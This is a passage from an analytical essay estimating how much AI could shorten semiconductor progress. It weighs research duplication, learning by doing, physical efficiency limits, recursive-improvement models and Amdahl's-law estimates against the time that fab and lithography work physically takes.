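| 1 | Bloom and colleagues' main estimate | 10 |
| 0.75 | Their alternative estimate | 5.6 |
| 0.4 | *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation | 2.5 |

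Bloom and colleagues expect more duplication if research effort doubles within a year than if it grows gradually, and AI could make it grow much faster than that. However, part of the penalty for expanding human teams comes from hiring less talented people, which copying an AI would avoid. The copies could also share results immediately, though they might all have the same ideas.

Making researchers faster doesn't cause this duplication, and it also speeds up steps that must be done in order. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, each requiring a month of thinking that depends on the previous step's result. Ten researchers can't solve it much sooner than one, but a researcher who thinks ten times as fast needs one month instead of ten. If each step also includes 80 days in the fab, though, thinking ten times as fast only shortens the step from 110 days to 83.

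Researchers also share wafers and machines. In the past, higher research spending paid for more equipment as well as more people, so Davidson's ratio includes the effect of both. Forethought expects a lower ratio for extra thinking alone, though probably still above one.

Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to √(thinking × experiments). Ten times as much thinking with the same number of wafers would make progress 3.2 times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it ten times as fast. If engineers cannot replace experiments with thought at all, extra thinking stops helping once there are enough ideas to keep the fab busy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar risk in AI research, where computers for experiments could be the scarce input. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist who models AI's effect on different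 research fields, finds that the effect depends on how strong such bottlenecks are, how many tasks AI can do and how well it does them.

### Learning by making chips

Some of the progress may have come from making chips rather than research. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total output to date doubles, because people find faults and improve their methods as they work. Economists call this learning by doing. If each doubling cuts costs by 25 percent, costs halve after 2.4 doublings, when total output has grown about 5.3-fold.

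It is hard to tell from long-run trends whether research or production mattered more to progress. Research, production and density all grew roughly exponentially for decades, so progress correlates well with both.

Individual cases are more informative. Intel's researchers found their new gate insulator by making test devices years before volume production, and NTT projected EUV images 33 years before any factory used the method. But chipmakers needed one or two nodes to learn to use EUV machines, according to ASML's Jos Benschop. The Chinese company SMEE also struggled to improve its lithography machines without customers running wafers on them. New techniques seem to come mainly from research, while getting them to work well in a factory depends more on production experience.

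If research is the main cause of progress, AI can speed it up by adding researchers, within the limits above. If production matters more, AI has to increase wafer output or learn more from each wafer. For example, if better analysis raised the cost saving per doubling of cumulative output from 25 to 35 percent, output would have to triple to halve costs, rather than grow 5.3-fold.

Learning by doing is fastest for a new producer. Going from 1,000 wafers to a million takes about ten doublings of cumulative output, which would cut costs by 94 percent if each doubling cut them by 25 percent. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month could reach a million in about 20 months. In the continuation case, the industry has already made so many wafers that it would have to match its entire past output to achieve one more doubling.

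### How each generation paid for the next

When transistors got cheaper, people found new uses for them. If the price of a transistor halves and customers buy 2.5 times as many, revenue rises by 25 percent, and chipmakers can spend some of the extra money on the next generation of chips. According to Davidson's report, the industry sold about $550 billion of chips a year in the early 2020s and spent about $70 billion on research and $130 billion on factories and equipment. That spending adds up to about 36 percent of sales.

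The cost of a new fab has grown faster than the industry's revenue. It rose 13-fold between 1998 and 2017, or about 15 percent a year, while revenue grew only about 6 percent a year from 2012 to 2020. If both trends continued, the cost of one fab would double relative to the industry's revenue about every nine years. TSMC could keep up because its revenue grew about 14 percent a year from 2011 to 2021, but companies with slower growth had more trouble paying for each new generation.

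Davidson guesses that demand for AI could raise growth in research spending from 4 or 5 percent a year to 17 percent once companies and governments recognise what advanced AI is worth. But if progress depends on all research to date, the extra spending would take time to have much effect. After ten years at the higher rate, cumulative research would be growing by only about 12 percent a year.

AI workers could shorten this delay because many copies could start at once, but somebody would still have to buy the wafers and machines for their experiments.

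### How far conventional chips can improve

Most estimates of the physical limits concern energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many calculations a conventional chip could ever do per joule. They counted two main losses, from switching transistors and from charging the wires between them:

energy per calculation = switches × energy per switch + wires × length × capacitance per length × voltage²

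They considered simple calculations on four-bit numbers and assumed that each takes 30 to 3,000 switches. The table shows their other assumptions.

| Quantity | Today | Range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Wire length per switch | about 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Wire capacitance per centimetre (picofarads) | about 2 | 0.2 to 2 |
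| Voltage | about 0.7 V | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

Wires are hard to improve. Their capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed since 2007, and insulators that would lower it are often too brittle for chipmaking. Voltage matters more because the energy lost in the wires scales with its square. Going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve that energy, and going to 0.1 volts would cut it 49-fold. But transistors barely switch off at such low voltages, and one estimate that Ho and colleagues cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts.

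Their central estimate is that conventional chips could become about 207 times as efficient as the H100, though the limit could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 1,000 times. Energy efficiency has been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold gain, or 7.7 doublings, would take about 21 years from the H100's release in 2022. If efficiency has stayed on that trend, about a 75-fold improvement remains at the end of 2026.

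Electricity also limits how cheap computing can get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Even if the chip were free, computing on it would still cost about one-eleventh as much.

### Landauer's limit

A different kind of chip might go much further. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, round Ho and colleagues' estimate to about 100-fold within current technology, but think a total improvement of about a million-fold may be possible. They base this on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

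kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature (300 K), this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.69 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. A calculation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one discards eight bits. Davidson and colleagues allow two more bits for intermediate steps, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule. That is about 3 million times as many as today's chips, which do about 10¹³.

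Ten erasures per calculation is optimistic. If a calculation erased 300 bits, the gap would shrink to 100,000-fold. Storing each bit with so little energy would also let heat flip bits at random. Ho and colleagues think reliable storage probably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. With both corrections, the possible improvement is only 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) shows that estimates of the room left depend heavily on how bit erasures are counted. If every transistor in an Intel processor of the time erased a bit in each clock cycle, the processor was only about three orders of magnitude from the Landauer limit. At the historical pace of improvement, chips would have closed that gap in less than 18 years. Under other assumptions, it would have taken up to 60 years.

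Reversible computing could get past Landauer's limit by keeping enough information to run each calculation backwards, so the chip never has to erase any. The circuits would also have to recover most of the energy they use for switching instead of releasing it as heat, which would require a substantial redesign.

### Room for denser chips

A chip can become more efficient without becoming denser, so these limits do not show how many doublings of density remain. Gates in a 3 nm process are about 48 nm apart. To estimate wire lengths, Ho and colleagues considered spacings from 38 nm, which a 2022 industry roadmap forecast for 2037, down to 2.5 nm. If transistors shrank equally in length and width, density would rise 1.6-fold (0.7 doublings) at 38 nm and about 370-fold (8.5 doublings) at 2.5 nm.

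The high figure leaves no space for electrical contacts. Xi and colleagues needed 36 nm for one transistor's gate, spacers and contact, even with a two-dimensional channel. Shrinking transistors by that proportion in both directions would raise density only 1.8-fold.

The chip industry's current plans are closer to the low figure. On imec's 2026 roadmap, gate spacing falls from 48 to 42 nm by about 2030, which fits 1.14 times as many gates into the same length. Stacked transistors, due in 2033 at the earliest, would add a factor of about 1.5. The combined factor is about 1.7, slightly less than one doubling, though better layouts and backside power could add to it.

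To double density five more times, to 32 times today's level, an AI would have to shrink the contacts as well as the gates, or stack many layers of transistors. Each extra layer adds process steps, so the cost per transistor might not fall even if density kept rising.

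## Estimates of how far AI could shorten the timeline

Estimates of what AI could do for chips range from unlimited progress within three years to output growing only 20 to 30 percent faster than it otherwise would. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about physical work. The estimate of unlimited progress comes from a thought experiment in which laboratories and factories speed up as much as the researchers do. If half the work on each doubling is physical and always takes nine months, progress can at most double in speed.

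### Chip engineers who run on their own chips

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined chip engineers who are themselves software running on the chips they make. Each time they double the speed of the chips, they also double their own speed. A doubling always takes 18 months of work as the engineers experience it. The first therefore takes 18 calendar months, but the engineers then think twice as fast and finish the next in 9, and so on:

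18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

An infinite number of doublings would fit into three years.

Yudkowsky also wrote this as an equation. When people work at constant speed, chip speed grows exponentially with calendar time t, so in suitable units it equals e^t. If engineers run on the chips, what counts is the time they have experienced, y, and chip speed becomes e^y. But chip speed is also how fast the engineers experience time, so

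dy/dt = e^y

Moving y to one side gives e^(−y) dy = dt. Integrating both sides gives e^(−y) = C − t, where C is a constant, and therefore

y = −ln(C − t)

As t approaches C, y grows without limit. For a starting pace of one doubling in 18 months, C is 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months. This is sooner than 36 months because in the equation the engineers benefit from every tiny improvement immediately, while in the series they wait for a full doubling.

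Yudkowsky made generous assumptions. In his scenario, everyone runs on the chips, so customers and investors keep up with the engineers. Robotic hands and sensors improve as fast as the chips, and nobody reaches a physical limit. He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and used it only to show how much growth changes when engineers run on computers instead of just using them.

He thought that better computers alone would make little difference. He guessed that a doubling might take 17 months instead of 18 if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years in the future. A commenter who had worked in process engineering at Intel disagreed, and thought such computers could make chip design hundreds of times as fast because designers depend heavily on simulation. But he cautiously assumed no gain for process development, since it takes a lot of physical experimentation and "much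 of that wouldn't go faster".

### Adding nine months of physical work

If half of each 18-month doubling were thinking and the other half were physical work that always takes nine months, such as processing and testing wafers, AI could at most halve the doubling time, however much it sped up the thinking. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of a fixed delay.

| Doubling | Thinking (months) | Physical work (months) | Total (months) |
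|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Second | 4.5 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Third | 2.25 | 9 | 11.25 |
| Tenth | 0.02 | 9 | 9.02 |

Ten doublings would take 108 months, about 18 for the thinking and 90 for the physical work. They would take 180 months without AI and 36 if the physical work sped up too. The compression factor is therefore 1.7 instead of 5 when the physical work doesn't speed up. With more doublings it approaches 2 but never exceeds it. If only three of the 18 months each doubling takes without AI were physical work, ten doublings would take 60 months, a factor of 3.

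Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves a general version of this result. He calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time. Progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough that the sum of all generation times is finite. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit. If the generation time has a minimum and each round multiplies computing speed by the same factor, progress speeds up at first and then settles into steady exponential growth at a faster rate than before.

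Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. His example of an especially slow loop is designing a successor to EUV lithography, which he estimates would take decades. AI might shorten that by a large factor, but he expects that each improvement would always take some minimum time.

Steady exponential growth can still be very fast. If computing speed doubled every nine months, it would increase about 10,000-fold in ten years. A fixed delay rules out an infinite rise, but a dramatic one is still possible if the delay is short enough.

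### Forethought's chip-technology loop

Forethought makes a more realistic case for faster progress. In its chip-technology feedback loop, AI does all the thinking now done by researchers at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. Better chips then run more AI workers, which improve the chips further.

Whether this loop speeds up depends on r, the number of times the technology doubles when total research to date doubles (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*). If the amount of AI labour is proportional to computing per dollar, doubling total research multiplies that labour by 2^r. The next doubling requires twice as much research, so it takes 2 / 2^r times as long. With r = 4, each doubling of research takes an eighth as long as the one before. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time, and with r = 0.8, each takes 15 percent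 longer.

Davidson and his co-authors start from the historical ratio of about five and adjust it.

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| All research spending, compared with computing per dollar | about 5 |
| Count only the thinking, assumed to be 60 percent of the research | about 3 |
| Better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI | about 6 |
| Progress gets harder over time | about 4 |
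| Experts think present chip technology is nearing its limits | lower, but "comfortably above 1" |

They put the chance that the loop would accelerate at very roughly 65 percent, if regulation and other human obstacles don't get in the way.

The starting value of five includes both better chip designs and better manufacturing. For density, the forecast of one doubling in the next ten years gave a ratio of only 1.3. Counting only the thinking reduces this to 0.8, which is below the threshold, and the allowance for more capable AI raises it to 1.6, before the last two adjustments. AI labour depends on computing per dollar, not on density, so these figures don't refute the estimate. But they suggest that better manufacturing might not keep the loop accelerating without better designs.

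We also can't tell from a value of r above 1 how long the first few rounds would take. Forethought estimates that it would take months to introduce a new technology into existing fabs and many more months to print a stock of new chips. New fabs would take years. When a commenter suggested that improvements to ASML's machines take longer because they often require new fabs, the authors agreed.

They still don't expect the slowest steps to determine the overall speed. They argue that AI would first speed up software and chip design, and that the more capable AI that resulted would find ways to shorten the other delays. That could well happen with delays caused by poor planning or too many tests. The argument is less convincing for a delay such as growing and polishing the glass for a mirror, unless AI also finds a different way to make the mirror.

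Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) gives estimates for the first stage, based on interviews about chip design. An AI designer that thought 100 times as fast as people might raise computing per dollar 1.5- to 4-fold in a year, two to four times the usual pace. A perfect design for a graphics processor might raise computing per dollar 10- to 100-fold. If that gain took two years, progress would be 4 to 14 times as fast as usual.

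These gains are large, but perfecting a chip's design yields them only once and doesn't improve the transistors. Forethought expects other kinds of chip research to add to the speedup, though the time needed to build new machines and fabs would limit how much.

### Two estimates of output

John Coleman, the Samsung engineer, gives a much lower estimate in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. He estimates that over the next two to three years, digital workers at ten times human speed would raise growth in the world's chip output from 7 percent a year to between 8.4 and 9.1 percent, even with capable humanoid robots. For chips made with 7 nm processes or better, growth would rise from 14 percent to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent. After three years of 9.1 percent growth, total chip output would be 30 percent above today's level, compared with 23 percent at 7 percent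 growth.

Coleman thinks AI could easily make engineers' own work 100 to 1,000 times as fast. But raising the yield of a leading-edge process has historically taken one to two years of running wafers, and assembling an EUV machine and setting it up in a fab takes seven to nine months. He expects better planning to save only three to six months of a fab's construction time.

Coleman doesn't calculate his 20 to 30 percent from these durations and calls the figure "ultimately a guess". It may be too low even for output. ASML's plan for 30 percent more EUV capacity in 2027 shows that, without any such AI, strong demand can expand even the hardest part of the supply chain faster than his baseline suggests. More machines don't immediately mean more chips, however.

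Since the estimate is about output and not process progress, Coleman's durations are more useful here than his growth rates.

Binder (2026) is far more optimistic about output in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He used American government data on what 402 industries buy from one another and assumed that AI and robots could do all the work. Such an economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays.

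But it would start slowly, because hardly any of the necessary robots exist. Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first, and electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two.

Coleman and Binder disagree less than their figures suggest, because Coleman looks two to three years ahead, when Binder's expansion would barely have started. Binder also assumes no new technology, so his result applies mainly to how fast AI could build the factories in the reconstruction case. Even there, his data describe whole industries, so a single part such as an EUV mirror could take much longer than the average.

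### How much thinking a new technology needs

AI might also try to replace today's chip technology. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a scenario in which AI first improves itself on existing computers, "without the need to build new chip factories first". The AI then orders custom proteins by post and uses them to build molecular machines that make much faster processors.

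Jacob Cannell, a critic of such scenarios, estimates that finding an entirely new route to much better computing hardware would take roughly as much intellectual work as people have put into today's chipmaking. Others in the debate replied that a well-organised AI might need much less work, because companies and economies coordinate badly.

Even if Cannell is right, the thinking might not take long. All the research to date amounts to about 20 years of work at the present rate, so AI workers who did 100 times as much research as people do now would match it in about ten weeks. Duplicated work would slow them down. Under the strongest duplication penalty mentioned earlier, a hundredfold increase in research counts as only a 6.3-fold increase (100^0.4 ≈ 6.3), so the same work would take about three years.

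But this counts only research effort. A completely new technology would have no fabs, no suppliers and no records of how its devices age. The AI would need time to create these, and the physical work might take longer than for another generation of silicon chips.

### Does steady progress reveal a speed limit?

Moore's law kept a steady pace for decades, even though the number of researchers, their computers and the problems they faced all changed. Some conclude that something other than human ingenuity must have set the pace, because people don't come up with good ideas at a steady rate. If so, adding more or smarter researchers might not speed up progress much.

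Simulation is one proposed limit on the speed of chip progress, but it probably wasn't the main one. Engineers have to simulate each new chip on the previous generation's computers, so the speed of those computers could determine how soon the next chip is ready. But chip density kept growing after clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s. And if simulation had been the main limit, a rich company could have overtaken its competitors by buying more computers and writing software that used them in parallel.

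A real limit on the speedup could also be high. If a year's progress needed one month of computing and eleven months of human work, AI that did the human work instantly would make progress 12 times as fast.

Planning better explains the steadiness. Chipmakers and their suppliers worked towards the same dates on a shared roadmap, and a company already on schedule had little reason to pay for faster simulations or a bigger team. Budgets also grew fairly smoothly because they depended on sales.

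The exceptions support this explanation. The industry went from releasing a new generation every three years to every two, Intel got about two generations ahead of the roadmap, and TSMC gained time by running night shifts. None of this could have happened if the industry had already been working at a fixed physical limit.

Hennessy notes that the roadmap lasted 25 years and ended about ten years ago, so the present slowdown between nodes also fits the idea that planning kept the pace steady. However, he says the roadmap ended because the work had become too hard, so the same difficulty may explain both the end of the roadmap and the slowdown. The steady pace is therefore weak evidence either way, and it makes more sense to look at how long each kind of physical work takes.

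### A formula for the speedup

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the speedup of a whole task when only part of it gets faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people who work with AI agents. Adding agents speeds up the routine parts of a project, but the parts that need new human judgement limit the total speedup. For chipmaking, physical work can take the place of human judgement in the formula:

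speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

Here f is the share of time that goes to physical work and s is the factor by which AI speeds up the thinking. If half the time goes to physical work and AI speeds up the thinking tenfold, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8.

| Physical share (f) | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
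| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Mathematics belongs near the top of the table. Binder notes that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems. An AI can try an argument, have a computer check a formal version of it, and try again without waiting for a wafer. The 2026 results are strong evidence that AI can do very hard thinking, but they don't show how long an etching experiment or an ageing test takes.

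The value of f is lower for chip design. Forethought estimates that an AI that thinks 100 times as fast would speed up design two- to fourfold. If the formula applies, f is between 0.24 and 0.5, so even in design, about a quarter to a half of the time would go to things that faster thinking doesn't speed up.

Biomedical research offers a comparison for s. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published speedups and concluded that future AI could make thinking tasks up to 100 times as fast and physical tasks up to 25 times as fast. It estimated that the AI available at the time gave a speedup of about 2. Eight senior researchers interviewed for the paper doubted that AI could greatly speed up designing and running experiments.

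The upper bound of 25 for physical work probably doesn't carry over to fabs. One of the largest physical speedups in the review came from an automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples at once and ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as people working by hand. Leading-edge fabs already run automated machines around the clock, so they have made most of this gain. If both upper bounds applied to a project that was half thinking and half physical work, the total speedup would be 1 / (0.5/25 + 0.5/100) = 40.

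The formula has two weaknesses. It assumes that thinking and physical work don't overlap, but engineers often plan the next experiment while wafers are still in the fab, so faster thinking saves less time than the formula predicts. It also leaves out the time saved when better thinking makes some physical work unnecessary, for example by ruling out a bad recipe before anyone tries it. In the estimates below, f therefore includes only physical work that better thinking could not have avoided.

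### Illustrative estimates for the three cases

The following estimates combine durations from earlier with several guesses. They are illustrations, not forecasts. "Low" means a low compression factor.

People took 65 years to develop the processes that an AI would have to rediscover, or 26 generations at two and a half years each. The middle estimate assumes that each generation needs six learning cycles, averaging 40 days each because early processes had far fewer layers than today's. The cycles then take 26 × 6 × 40 = 6,240 days, or about 17 years. If the AI must also build ten new kinds of machine one after another, at 18 months each, that adds 15 years, for a total of 32 years of physical work.

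For reconstruction, assume that people with today's published knowledge, but no machines, would need 25 years. This is a guess, slightly longer than the roughly 20 years that several forecasts imply for China's EUV effort, which can still buy many parts abroad. The middle estimate for the physical work is 13 years:

- 4 years to build factories for glass, mirrors, pumps and chemicals, about as long as Zeiss has taken over the first part of its expansion
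- 4 years to build the first lithography machines and run them at full power
- 4 years for 18 learning cycles of 80 days, three times the usual six because the AI would be solving the problems of several generations at once
- 1 year for three rounds of ageing tests and corrections

The AI can build the fab while it makes the machines, so the fab adds no time.

In both of these cases, the low estimate assumes half as much physical work again and the high estimate assumes half as much.

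Continuation means doubling density once more, which industry sources expect to take people 10 years. The best guide is Intel's new transistor gate, where finding the right materials immediately would have saved only about half the time. This suggests that 5 of the 10 years would be physical work. If the two years of tests on faulty films were also unavoidable, the physical share rises to about 70 percent, or 7 years, which is the low estimate of how much AI could shorten the timeline. The high estimate leaves 3 years, enough for six 120-day learning cycles and another year for new machines and ageing tests.

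In the low estimates, AI thinks 10 times as fast as people, which is Coleman's assumption. It thinks 30 times as fast in the middle estimates and 100 times as fast in the high ones.

The estimates that include robots are based on having enough of them from the start. In the first two cases, robots make the physical work 1.4 times as fast, which matches the difference in speed between recent fab construction in the United States and Taiwan. In the continuation case, they make it only 1.1 times as fast, because the fabs are already automated and robots would mostly help make, install and repair machines.

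| Case and estimate | Physical share (f) | Time without robots | Factor without robots | Time with robots | Factor with robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery, low | 0.74 | 50 years | 1.3 | 36 years | 1.8 |
| Rediscovery, middle | 0.49 | 33 years | 2.0 | 24 years | 2.7 |
| Rediscovery, high | 0.25 | 16 years | 3.9 | 12 years | 5.5 |
| Reconstruction, low | 0.78 | 20 years | 1.2 | 14 years | 1.7 |
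| Reconstruction, middle | 0.52 | 13 years | 1.9 | 10 years | 2.6 |
| Reconstruction, high | 0.26 | 7 years | 3.7 | 5 years | 5.2 |
| Continuation, low | 0.70 | 7 years | 1.4 | 7 years | 1.5 |
| Continuation, middle | 0.50 | 5 years | 1.9 | 5 years | 2.1 |
| Continuation, high | 0.30 | 3 years | 3.3 | 3 years | 3.6 |

Without robots, the middle factors are all close to 2 because physical work takes about half the time in each case. This is partly a coincidence of the guesses.

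The factors for reconstruction leave out the benefit of knowing what works. Compared with the 65 years that people originally took, the middle estimate without robots is 4.9 times as fast. Knowing what works accounts for a factor of 2.6 (65 / 25), and AI accounts for the remaining factor of 1.9. Rapidus, the fastest human follower, will reach a factor of about 3 if it meets its schedule, and it bought its machines. The middle estimate may be too optimistic, because it has AI reaching 4.9 while also building its own machines.

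The continuation factors depend on how fast people would progress without AI. If equipment makers and chipmakers halve their development times by working side by side, as Applied Materials hopes, and start new generations twice as often, people might need only five years for the next doubling. The middle estimate would then give AI no advantage, unless AI gained from the same changes.

### Which assumption matters most

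The table below changes one assumption at a time in the middle estimate for continuation.

| Change | Compression factor |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 |
| AI thinks 10 times as fast instead of 30 | 1.8 |
| AI thinks infinitely fast | 2.0 |
| Robots are available | 2.1 |
| Half as much unavoidable physical work | 3.6 |

Once AI thinks ten times as fast as people, further speed hardly matters. The amount of physical work that remains matters most. Robots make a bigger difference to rediscovery and reconstruction, where the AI has to build much more, but even there, halving the physical work would help more than robots would.

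An AI project could reduce the physical work by running wafers faster, using fewer learning cycles and starting production earlier. AI's ability to choose the right experiments may therefore matter more than its speed.

A tenfold speedup would be much harder. Even if AI thinks 100 times as fast as people, f would have to be about 0.09. For a doubling that takes people ten years, this leaves 11 months for all the unavoidable physical work, including new machines and ageing tests. That is enough time for only two consecutive wafer runs at 120 days each, or 22 at 15 days each, Rapidus' target for priority lots.
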